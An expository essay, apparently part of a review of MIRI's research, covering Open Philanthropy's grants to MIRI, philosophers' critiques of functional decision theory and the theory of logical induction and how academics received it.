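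In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) describes this as by far the largest contribution MIRI had received. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) cites a favorable review of logical induction as a main reason for the increase. The "very positive" review came from a machine-learning researcher generally regarded in the field as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was so excited about MIRI's technical research. The other main reason was that Open Philanthropy had by then made several more grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

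The favorable review is weaker evidence of academic acceptance than it might seem. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer and had looked for someone already interested in AI safety. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it skeptical of the value of MIRI's research. It had become more confident only that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", and such a chance can justify a grant even if most experts expect the work to fail.

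In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years, seeing the basic pros and cons much as before. It gave a further $7,703,750 in 2020. Both grants were for general support, and MIRI was by then keeping most of its new results private, so neither grant is much evidence of what experts thought of agent foundations.

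## Functional decision theory and the philosophers

Dewey rated MIRI's decision theory highly, but most outside philosophers who have written about functional decision theory (FDT) in detail think it is wrong. Still, a leading philosophy journal published a defense of FDT, and a philosopher who prefers causal decision theory has worked on FDT's hardest technical problem.

### How the three theories calculate

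The philosopher Alexander Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), writes evidential, causal and functional decision theory in one notation. A decision situation Δ has a set of possible states, a probability measure P for the agent's beliefs about them, a set of options, and a value V(*a*, *s*) for taking option *a* in state *s*. Each theory scores an option by a weighted average of its possible values:

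EDT(Δ, *a*) = Σₛ P(*s* | *a*) × V(*a*, *s*)

CDT(Δ, *a*) = Σₛ P(*s* ‖ *a*) × V(*a*, *s*)

FDT(Δ, *a*) = Σₛ P(*s* ‖ argmaxₓ δ(Δ, *x*) = *a*) × V(*a*, *s*)

The theories differ only in the weights. The single bar in EDT stands for ordinary conditional probability, so the weight is how likely the state is given that the agent takes the option. The double bar in CDT stands for a "what if" supposition, which Kocurek treats for simplicity as the probability that *s* would hold if the agent were to do *a*. FDT applies the same kind of supposition to the agent's decision algorithm, δ, a mathematical function that gives every option a score. "Argmax" picks out the option with the highest score, so an FDT agent asks what would happen if her algorithm ranked *a* highest.

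If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time, then under EDT one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Under CDT, the opaque box has the same probability *q* of being full whatever the agent does.

| Theory | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT | *q* × $1,000,000 | *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
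| FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Under CDT, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing for any value of *q*. FDT gives the same figures as EDT, but for a different reason. The predictor has a model of the agent's algorithm, so if the algorithm had favored two boxes, the predictor would probably have foreseen that and left the opaque box empty.

EDT and FDT disagree when a correlation has nothing to do with prediction. In the smoking lesion problem, a hypothetical lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. EDT recommends not smoking, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. CDT and FDT recommend smoking, because neither the act nor the algorithm behind it affects whether the agent has the lesion.

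### One paper accepted and one rejected

The two main papers on FDT defend nearly the same theory with different examples. In the journal manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares look for cases they expect to be uncontroversial. They admit that Newcomb's problem can't settle anything because philosophers' intuitions about it are too divided.

Their case against EDT uses a blackmail letter. A woman hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumor is true, sends her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if the house is clean and she will pay, or the house is infested and she will refuse. Once she has the letter, paying is excellent evidence that the house is clean, so EDT recommends paying. But paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. Someone who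 would pay is as likely to have an infestation as someone who would refuse, and also loses $1,000 whenever the house is clean.

Levinstein and Soares argue against CDT using variations on an old story in which Death, who predicts people perfectly, tells a woman that he will come for her tomorrow. He has already decided which city to go to, and she survives only if she is in a different one. Suppose survival is worth $1,000 to her, and she can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo for free. Someone then offers to sell her a truly random coin for $1. Even Death cannot predict how it will land, so using it gives her a 50% chance of living, while without it she is certain to die. If she is a causal decision theorist, she treats Death's location as fixed. If Death is in Damascus with probability *d*, staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − *d*) and leaving is worth $1,000 × *d*, so one of them is always worth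 at least $500. The coin is worth $500 − $1 = $499, so she turns it down. The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised this case, and Levinstein and Soares allow that some version of CDT might escape it.

They think every standard version fails in a case of their own, in which the person can also climb Mount Olympus. The climb is expensive, but anyone who dies there gets to talk with the gods.

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
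|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Both cities pay more than Olympus in every column, so CDT rules out the climb. But Death will be wherever the person goes, so she would get $0 in either city and $500 on Olympus. EDT and FDT therefore both recommend climbing.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use cases in which FDT's advice strikes most people as strange. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see $1,000 in one box and $1,000,000 in the other. The predictor filled the second box only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. CDT and EDT both recommend taking everything, but FDT recommends leaving the $1,000, because an agent whose algorithm takes it would probably have found the second box empty.

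In another case, a blackmailer threatens to release information that would cost the agent $1,000,000 unless she pays him $1,000. He makes the threat only if he predicts that she will pay. Suppose he wrongly predicts payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse. Refusers then lose $900 on average, while payers always lose $1,000, so FDT recommends refusing, even after the agent has received the threat. If his error rate were above 0.1%, FDT would recommend paying.

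The best defense of these verdicts compares them with a problem from Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. Once he is safe he has nothing to gain by paying, so CDT and EDT agents would not pay, and the driver, predicting this, leaves them to die. Many people think it is rational to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the transparent boxes problem has the same structure, since in both cases a predictor gives something worth $1,000,000 to agents it expects to give up $1,000 at the end. They also note that a CDT agent with advance warning would bind herself to leave the $1,000. Some causal decision theorists accept this and say it can be rational to bind oneself now to an act that will be irrational later.

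Neither paper fully explains how to suppose that an algorithm has an output it does not have, and both acknowledge this. The *Journal of Philosophy* accepted one of them anyway, so the gap alone probably does not explain the other's rejection. Levinstein and Soares also asked readers to accept less, since a philosopher could agree with them about Olympus without agreeing to refuse a blackmailer or leave behind $1,000 in plain sight. Still, this is only one acceptance and one rejection, and luck with referees matters a good deal at journals that reject almost all submissions.

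### Why Schwarz thinks FDT is wrong

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the rejected paper and later published parts of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He separates his reasons for thinking the theory wrong from his reasons for not recommending publication, remarking that arguments in published papers rarely convince him either.

Schwarz finds FDT's recommendations "insane". Suppose someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and knows that nothing like this will happen again. FDT may recommend refusing, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this person is already being blackmailed, and that "not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He concedes that this is not much of an objection, since neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

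Schwarz gives a more substantial answer to the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people who face the same blackmail letter, those who follow CDT do far better. FDT agents do better only if we also count how seldom they receive such letters. Schwarz thinks it makes sense to count this when an engineer is choosing what kind of agent to build, but even then the result depends on the environment, and the engineer should build something else if somebody punishes FDT agents.

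He adds a case in which he thinks FDT agents do worse on any measure. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them, even though he will be miserable. One reader of Schwarz's post objected that the cases where FDT loses are logically impossible if the predictions are perfect and rare if the predictions are good but imperfect. Schwarz replied that he had meant imperfect predictions. He agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average, but saw no statistical sense in which they do better in this case.

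Schwarz also explains why refusing blackmail and cooperating with a twin look attractive. A vengeful agent prefers ruin to paying, and an agent who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own prefers to stay silent. Both can follow CDT and still get the benefits Yudkowsky and Soares want. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations almost never arise. His proposal answers the engineering argument only if the designer is free to change what the agent wants. Someone who wants a selfish agent that resists blackmail still needs something other than CDT.

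### What the referee report criticized

Schwarz thought the paper made a significant point but was unclear, poorly connected to earlier literature and weakly argued. He published six lightly edited complaints.

- **It was unclear what the agent supposes.** Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes ask what would happen if the agent took one box, and sometimes what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. Suppose the agent can see that a box is empty. If she took only that box, Schwarz writes, then in ordinary English she would get an empty box. He advised dropping all claims about the act and defining FDT only by what its algorithm outputs, as Kocurek's formula does.

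- **The paper said too little about impossible suppositions.** FDT asks agents to suppose mathematical falsehoods, and Schwarz knew of no good model of how to do this. He also asked what else should change. If FDT gave a different answer in one problem, would its answers to other problems stay the same? Without a rule for this, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act elsewhere.

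- **A borrowed theorem probably does not apply.** Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem by James Joyce, similar to von Neumann and Morgenstern's, covers FDT. Schwarz replied that Joyce's theorem requires an act to be certain on the supposition used to evaluate it. In the blackmail case, supposing that FDT recommends refusal makes it likely that there is no blackmail, and hence no refusal.

- **The claim that FDT "outperforms" its rivals was vague.** Yudkowsky and Soares limit it to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior in the dilemma at hand. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is then unfair, since the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.

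- **Two precursors were missing.** Schwarz named Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory" and David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*, both of which closely resemble FDT and respond to the same kinds of cases.

- **The attacks on CDT and EDT were unoriginal, superficial or mistaken.** Many of the supposed counterexamples were already well known, and defenders of each theory had answered them. Schwarz also denied that causal decision theorists have to imagine an agent's act changing while her decision function stays the same.

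Yudkowsky and Soares partly concede the complaint about performance in their preprint. They imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts as a copy of an FDT agent would. The game looks unfair to FDT, but it punishes only actions, and they have no general way to say what is wrong with it. Levinstein and Soares accept another awkward case, in which one in five people has a lesion that makes them readier to shoot a tyrant and certain to miss. A miss is worth −30 and a hit 10. In one version of the case, FDT recommends shooting because 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, even though most of the people who shoot have the lesion and shooters may do worse on average. Levinstein and Soares blame any such shortfall on factors outside FDT's control. They may be right, but causal decision theorists say much the same about Newcomb's problem.

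The complaint about precursors bears on how original FDT was. Gauthier argued that it is rational to be disposed to cooperate with others who share that disposition, and then to act on it even when cheating would pay. Edward McClennen similarly argued, in his theory of resolute choice, that an agent should carry out the plan she earlier adopted as best, even when she would choose differently if she started afresh. FDT adds the idea that one algorithm can run in several places, so a choice can be linked to a prediction or a twin without any earlier plan. The preprint cites a 1994 article by Gauthier, along with work by Wolfgang Spohn and Christopher Meacham, but only in a sentence listing ideas "reminiscent of FDT". Levinstein and Soares give their precursors about as little space, so such brief treatment alone would not have kept a paper out of every good journal.

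Schwarz, a referee for the paper, recommended that the journal accept a resubmission after major revisions. The editors rejected it because it still had serious problems after one round of revision. Schwarz thought that a few more rounds could probably have made it publishable. He mainly blamed the rejection on a lack of clarity and accuracy, and denied that it was because Yudkowsky and Soares worked outside academia. He was defending his own field's standards, but most of his complaints were about things that they could have fixed.

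### MacAskill's critique and the bomb

The moral philosopher William MacAskill posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) on the rationalist forum LessWrong, where many readers favor FDT. He wrote it quickly at the suggestion of the researcher Carl Shulman, who wanted to understand why academic decision theorists and people on the forum disagreed. MacAskill warned that the post was sloppier than a philosophy paper.

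His main example has two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to see which box she would take. If the predictor expected the agent to take Right, she put a bomb in Left. Otherwise she put nothing there. The predictor makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right and therefore put a bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and has a happy life ahead of her, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

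CDT and EDT both recommend paying $100 for Right. FDT recommends Left, because if the agent's algorithm chose Left, the simulation would almost certainly have chosen it too and there would be no bomb. MacAskill thinks this breaks a principle any decision theory should respect: if an agent is certain of the state of the world and of what each act will bring, she should choose the act with the best result.

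Abram Demski of MIRI replied that the agent should judge her choice by the probabilities that held before she saw the bomb. Someone who would choose Left avoids paying the $100 in all but one in a trillion trillion cases, so by those probabilities Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. Demski compares the unlucky agent to a gambler who took a very good bet, lost, and now complains that the bet was irrational. But unlike the gambler, who cannot take back the bet, the agent can still avoid the bomb. Siding with Demski requires thinking that a policy's value in advance gives the agent a reason to follow it even after she has seen the bomb, which MacAskill denies.

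MacAskill had a simpler objection to judging choices by earlier probabilities. Someone who used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches, but has since learned that she prefers hummus, should obviously choose hummus. Demski agreed, and explained that his standard ranks whole policies, so "take whichever you turn out to like" beats "always take avocado". The two standards give different answers only when someone's response to information affects what she is likely to see, as in the bomb case.

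Another defender made a more limited reply. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, then a person who sees one knows that the predictor has made a rare mistake, and she can safely take Right. If the simulated agent did see a bomb, the person cannot tell whether she is the simulation. A purely selfish person should still take Right, because the choice matters to her only if she is real. The defender conceded that updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT that judges policies in advance, cannot represent this kind of selfishness. He thought this might be a problem for a theory of human choice, but saw little reason to build AI systems with such values.

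MacAskill also argued that most predictors would not need to know anyone's algorithm. In his example, Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take both, and the predictor considers only where people come from. FDT would then recommend taking both boxes, although one-boxing in Newcomb's problem was a large part of its appeal. Levinstein and Soares had already accepted this result for a predictor who looks only at eye color, and Demski was also willing to take both boxes when the prediction is crude enough. This position is consistent, but it means FDT does not support the general view that people should take one box whenever one-boxers tend to get rich.

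A deeper problem is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. MacAskill describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. The two calculators compute the same function if the foreign sign means "positive", and different functions if it means "negative". Whether the predictor has run the agent's algorithm, and therefore what FDT advises, seems to depend on a similar choice of interpretation. Demski called this a big challenge. He thought we need facts about computation anyway, for instance to say which systems are conscious, but he did not claim to have an account of them. This objection is harder to dismiss than the bomb because it does not depend on intuitions about what is rational.

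Like Schwarz, MacAskill thought the claim that FDT gets the most utility conflated several measures. A decision theory can be used to assess acts or the kind of person or procedure that produces them, and MacAskill would apply CDT to both. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act even if it is best to be someone who cooperates. Demski replied that CDT and EDT would often recommend switching to FDT for future problems, whereas FDT recommends sticking with FDT. He agreed that the paper had "dropped the ball" by not defining a setting in which its claim of superiority was precise, and suggested single-player games, where the best policy in advance is well defined.

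### Supposing that mathematics is different

FDT's main technical difficulty comes from counterpossibles, which are conditionals whose "if" part is impossible. An algorithm is a mathematical function, and its output on a given input is as fixed as the sum 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,336. If an agent's algorithm recommends one box, asking what would happen if it recommended two is like asking what would happen if that sum were different.

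Schwarz explains why this is worse than ordinary make-believe. When mathematicians suppose, falsely, that there is a largest prime number, they derive a contradiction, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. By that reasoning, if FDT recommended two boxes, the opaque box would be empty, and it would also be full and contain a round square. He adds that the agent's beliefs may stop obeying the laws of probability, because she would have to stay certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic while accepting something they rule out.

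Yudkowsky and Soares call counterpossibles FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, but think the difficulty is technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from a conjecture that may turn out to be false. In the paper, they assume that the agent has a graph showing which events depend on her algorithm's output, just as users of CDT often start from a causal graph. Researchers have methods for working out causal graphs from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has such a method for these logical graphs. Demski thought the difficulty would seem damning if any rival theory could avoid it, though he suspected that none could.

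Kocurek argues that most human agents do not face the problem. The phrase "my decision algorithm" is ambiguous in the same way as "the number of planets". The number of planets could have been seven, because the solar system could have formed differently, but the number eight, which the phrase actually picks out, could not have been seven. Yudkowsky and Soares use "my algorithm" as a fixed name for one function, which makes a different output impossible. If the phrase instead means "whatever algorithm I use", a different output is possible, because the agent could have used another algorithm.

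Kocurek thinks this reading still gives the results that FDT's defenders want in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and the original story of Death in Damascus. It also suits people better, since hardly anyone knows which function describes their own decisions. Schwarz had suggested something similar in 2018 when he asked why the agent could not just suppose that she is the kind of person who chooses *a*. The reading works most smoothly when a predictor has studied the agent, because the prediction would have been different if the agent's algorithm had been different. Whether it works for a distant twin is less clear, because my twin's algorithm might have stayed the same if mine had been different. Kocurek does not discuss that case.

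The solution fails for an agent who is certain of her own algorithm and stays certain of it while supposing that it gives a different answer. She cannot take the supposition to be about some other algorithm, so what she supposes is again impossible. Kocurek calls this kind of certainty Counterfactual Robustness. Most people don't have it, so the solution works for them, but a few might, such as a decision theorist so convinced of FDT that she is sure she would follow it whatever it recommended. It is more natural to assume Counterfactual Robustness for artificial agents that can read their own source code. These are the agents that MIRI most wanted to understand, and that Soares and Fallenstein had in mind when they began this work.

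Kocurek thinks the problem is open but solvable for those agents. Philosophers already have several theories of counterpossibles, including some that add impossible worlds to the possible ones. He prefers to treat an impossible supposition as a change in what words mean. On this view, someone who supposes that a contradiction is true is using "not" in a nonstandard way. A theorist who keeps the ordinary meaning of "not" can then describe that person's beliefs with ordinary probabilities, which answers Schwarz's worry about the laws of probability. An agent could test a counterpossible by looking for interpretations that make its first part true and checking whether they also make its second part true. But there are a vast number of interpretations, and Kocurek has no general rule for which ones are reasonable, which an FDT agent would need before she could calculate anything.

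### What other philosophers did with the theory

Kocurek's paper is the clearest case of an outside philosopher building on FDT. He says he is a causal decision theorist and disagrees with FDT's defenders about the supposed counterexamples to CDT, but he grants their verdicts to work on FDT's logic. He presented the project at a summer workshop on AI, language and cognition at Dartmouth before the paper appeared in the proceedings of the Amsterdam Colloquium.

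Schwarz and MacAskill both argued against FDT in posts rather than journal articles. Their objections still entered the academic literature through Kocurek, who cites both posts as sources of the main objections to the theory. Schwarz said he published his report partly to explain why FDT had trouble gaining traction in academic philosophy, and MacAskill wrote his critique because academic decision theorists had said so little about the theory in public. The argument has continued on LessWrong, where several new posts on FDT linked to MacAskill's critique in June and July 2026.

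## Logical induction and the problem of logical omniscience

In functional decision theory, an agent supposes that a mathematical question has a different answer from its actual one. Logical induction deals with the more ordinary problem of not yet knowing the answer. Philosophers had worked on this problem for half a century when MIRI posted its preprint on logical induction in 2016. The result interested mathematicians and computer scientists, a few of whom have built on it or tried to replace it. But a philosopher who wrote a long article on the same problem in 2020 did not cite it.

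### Why probability theory demands certainty

Most people would give a probability of about 10% to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues use this claim to show that the standard laws of probability forbid such an answer. Under those laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the claim is true, it is a theorem of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be equally certain about the digit. If the claim is false, the same argument gives its negation a probability of 1. The laws therefore permit only 0 or 1, and nobody can tell which is right without working out the digit.

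The usual argument for these laws is the Dutch book, a set of bets that a person finds acceptable one by one but that together are sure to lose money. Someone who gives the claim a probability of 10% should be willing to sell, for 11 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. If it is a 7, the seller loses 89 cents in every logically possible world. The bookie only needs to know one mathematical fact that the seller doesn't. The philosopher Ellery Eells made this point in 1990 and concluded that the standard was implausibly strong.

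The statistician I. J. Good had recognized the conflict by 1950. Pettigrew (2020) explains in *Logical ignorance and logical learning* that the conflict did little harm in the problems to which people first applied the theory. When someone estimates a coin's bias from twenty tosses, the logical relations between the hypotheses and the evidence are easy to see. But a first-year logic student who has just learned to use truth tables might have to check the formula ((p → q) → p) → p. The formula is true in every case, but she is surely not irrational if she has doubts about it before she fills in the table.

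### What philosophers had proposed

In 1967, Ian Hacking answered this by changing the list of worlds in which the bettor has to lose. The standard argument uses every logically possible world and no others. Hacking used the "personally possible" worlds, those that the person has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other means. Before anyone calculates the digit, the list includes both a world in which it is a 7 and a world in which it is a 3. The person who sold the ticket for 11 cents makes a profit if the digit is a 3, so the loss is no longer certain.

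Daniel Garber used a similar idea in 1983 to deal with the problem of old evidence. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, so its probability was already 1. Learning something that already has a probability of 1 cannot change any other probability, yet the anomaly supported Einstein's theory. Garber proposed that scientists had learned a new logical fact, that the theory entails the anomaly, and that this fact can have its own probability.

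The philosopher David Corfield gave an example in the comments on *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*. A student is 50% sure that her formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its top cut off is correct. A friend tells her that if she sets the height to zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. She already knew the area of a ring, but not that her formula would produce it. A correct formula is certain to pass this test. If the probability that her formula is wrong and passes anyway is 0.1, her confidence should rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%.

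In 2004, Haim Gaifman modeled a person as reasoning logically only within a limited language at any one time, so the person doesn't have to respect logical relations that this language cannot express.

Hacking's proposal allows for ignorance of the digit, but it does not explain why 10% is a better answer than 99%. If worlds with every possible digit are on the list, no probability leads to a sure loss. Garrabrant and his co-authors wanted a standard for this situation, in which a reasoner suspects a mathematical pattern but has not proved it.

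### The criterion step by step

Garrabrant and colleagues kept the Dutch book argument but limited the bookie's computing power. They imagine a market that sells shares in mathematical sentences, where a share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On each day *n*, the market prices every sentence between 0 and 1, and this price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence on that day.

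A slow process that proves theorems runs alongside the market. By day *n* it has produced a finite list, Dₙ, which only gets longer. For example, Dₙ could contain every theorem that has a proof of at most *n* characters in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers.

A trader is a rule that sets how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, based on the day and all prices so far. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to produce its orders for day *n* grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

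Whether a trader has beaten the market depends on the value of its holdings in every "plausible" world, because many shares have no settled value yet. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence, and it is plausible on day *n* if it makes everything in Dₙ true and obeys the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower limit but no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

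Suppose the market offers a new sentence at 50 cents every day, and the process always proves it the next day. A trader buys one share a day.

| Day | Sentences already proved | Net worth if today's sentence is false | Net worth if today's sentence is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| 10 | 9 | $4.00 | $5.00 |

The trader never risks more than 50 cents of its own money and gains 50 cents a day forever, so this market is not a logical inductor. In a logical inductor, the prices of the new sentences would rise toward $1 as one after another turned out to be a theorem.

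A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the process has proved "A or B", at least one of A and B is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. A market that kept offering these prices would lose without limit.

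Traders must also respond continuously to prices, which means a tiny change in price can cause only a small change in their orders. This rule deals with sentences about the market itself, such as one that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, the market would lose money at every price. A continuous trader has to move gradually from buying to selling, so at some price in between it does neither.

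The same fact makes it possible to build a logical inductor. The algorithm combines the efficient traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and limits each one's losses so that none can bankrupt the whole. It then looks for prices at which the large trader would buy and sell almost nothing. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. If the large trader cannot exploit the market, none of the traders it combines can either.

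### Two theorems and their limits

One of the main theorems is that a logical inductor's probabilities become fully consistent in the limit. The price of each sentence settles at a fixed value, and these values obey the laws of probability, with every theorem at 1 and every contradiction at 0. The proof shows that a trader could profit if this were false. If a theorem's price settled at 95 cents, a trader could wait until the theorem was proved and then buy a share every day, making 5 cents each time. If a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high.

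Demski had already published a computable method with this property in 2012, and it is easy to satisfy part of it trivially, by giving every sentence a probability of 0 until someone proves it. The more impressive theorem is about speed. Take any list of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that a computer can write down efficiently, however long their proofs are. Then the probability of φₙ on day *n* approaches 1 as *n* grows:

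Pₙ(φₙ) → 1

For example, suppose that a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that it does. Running the program on input *n* would settle that case, but might take vastly more than *n* days. A logical inductor still learns to be nearly certain by day *n* that the output for that input is one of the three. If it kept setting the price of such claims too low, a trader could buy a share in one, wait for that case to be proved, collect the profit and start again. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

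Another result is that the probability a logical inductor gives to a distant digit of pi being a 7 approaches 10%, provided that no efficient method, even one that can see the market's prices, can pick out distant digits that are more likely than others to be 7s. Garrabrant and his co-authors list 17 properties that they or earlier writers had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to satisfy two of these, being computable and being hard to exploit, and proved that ten others follow. This is probably the best argument that the criterion is natural.

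Logical induction fails three of the remaining five criteria. A logical inductor does not run efficiently, and it cannot decide which questions deserve more thought. It also need not become certain of a general law after seeing every instance of it, though no computable method can guarantee that certainty and also be consistent in the limit. It was unclear whether logical induction met the other two criteria, which were dealing properly with old evidence and giving sensible answers to counterpossible questions. FDT needs such answers, so logical induction did not fill the main gap in MIRI's decision theory.

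The guarantees also don't cover the prices on any particular day. The theorem about speed shows that the prices will be accurate after some point, but sets no limit on how late that point is. Someone could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and the market would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and his co-authors call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

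### How much of it was new

Garrabrant and his co-authors credit earlier work generously. They describe their approach as similar in spirit to Hacking's, although they consider his methods unsatisfactory, and say that in 1967 Leonard Savage had stated several of the properties they prove. They took the idea of limiting the bookie's computing time partly from an essay by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. They also say that their use of a betting market to produce beliefs bears "heavy resemblance" to a 2012 learning algorithm by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock.

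Their review of related work does not mention defensive forecasting, which is at least as close. It comes from game-theoretic probability, Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk's approach to defining probability through betting games. A forecaster announces a probability for an event, a skeptic decides how much to bet at that price, and then both learn what happened. If the skeptic's bet depends continuously on the price, the forecaster can always stop the skeptic from making money. If the skeptic would buy at low prices and sell at high ones, there is a price in between at which the skeptic bets nothing, and the forecaster announces that. If the skeptic would buy at every price, the forecaster announces 1, and if the skeptic would sell at every price, 0.

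This is essentially how a logical inductor finds its prices. The new part is applying the method to all of mathematics at once. In the forecasting game, each round ends with an outcome that settles the bets. In logical induction, the market prices infinitely many logically related sentences, some of which are never proved or disproved. It therefore needs the plausible worlds to value a trader's shares, and the results about outpacing proof have no obvious counterpart in the forecasting game. Garrabrant and his co-authors say their review of earlier work is incomplete, so the omission is not necessarily significant, but it makes the central technique look more original than it was.

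### Mathematicians and computer scientists respond

The best early record of what academics thought of logical induction is the discussion at the *n*-Category Café, a group blog read by mathematicians, physicists and philosophers. Corfield, who had written about degrees of belief in mathematics years earlier and met much skepticism, was disappointed. He thought one of the most interesting questions was what gives a mathematician good reason to believe a conjecture, and that logical induction did little to answer it. His own answer, following George Pólya, was mainly analogy. Leonhard Euler, for example, treated (sin *x*)/*x* like an ordinary polynomial and got a correct result long before anyone could justify the step.

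The mathematician Mike Shulman asked whether a logical inductor could detect analogies. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of its inventors, answered that in one sense it could. If a computer can efficiently list two series of hard statements that are usually true or false together, the prices in one series will come to reflect those in the other. Shulman found this philosophically interesting but doubted that many real analogies fit the description, and Benson-Tilsen agreed. He added that if mathematicians' creative leaps follow some efficient procedure, then a trader could use that procedure too, and the market would have to do at least as well. This may be true, but it leaves open what the procedure is, which is what Corfield wanted to know.

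Qiaochu Yuan, who wrote the post, replied that how people use analogies is a question for cognitive science, whereas logical induction describes an ideal. The Fields medalist Terence Tao pointed to a rival idea by the computer scientist Boaz Barak that did not yet have a rigorous framework. John Baez recommended looking at economists' work on bounded rationality, the study of decision-makers for whom thinking takes time and effort. Soares replied that he hoped logical induction would lead to a good theory of bounded rationality. The nine-day discussion shows that good mathematicians thought the subject worth arguing about, though none of them said they would work on it.

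The short version of the paper appeared the next year at Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK), a conference for computer scientists, economists and philosophers. The same conference later published *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), the work that comes closest to what Soares had hoped for. That paper applies a related idea to choices. Its agent faces a series of decisions, and in each one it picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. The agent also has a collection of hypotheses, each of which gives a recommended option and an estimate of its reward.

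A rational agent of this kind must meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it by taking the actions it recommends, and the rewards from those tests must fall further and further short of the predictions.

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a sure payment, which varies from round to round, and a bet that pays the value of a distant binary digit of pi (0 or 1). One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. This promise always holds, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least as high as the sure payment. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 1/2. If the digits are unpredictable, this promise also holds on average, so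 the agent's estimate must approach at least 1/2. Because the agent can't overestimate, it has to earn the larger of the two amounts. It can do so only by taking the bet when the sure payment is below 1/2 and the sure payment when it is above 1/2, with exceptions that become vanishingly rare.

The theory also covers a case in which logical omniscience leads to a contradiction. The first of two options gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 1 if the agent's own program chooses the first, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical truth would know which option it was about to choose, and would then prefer the one it was not going to choose. The agent in the new theory learns that choosing the second option always gives 0, and settles on the first.

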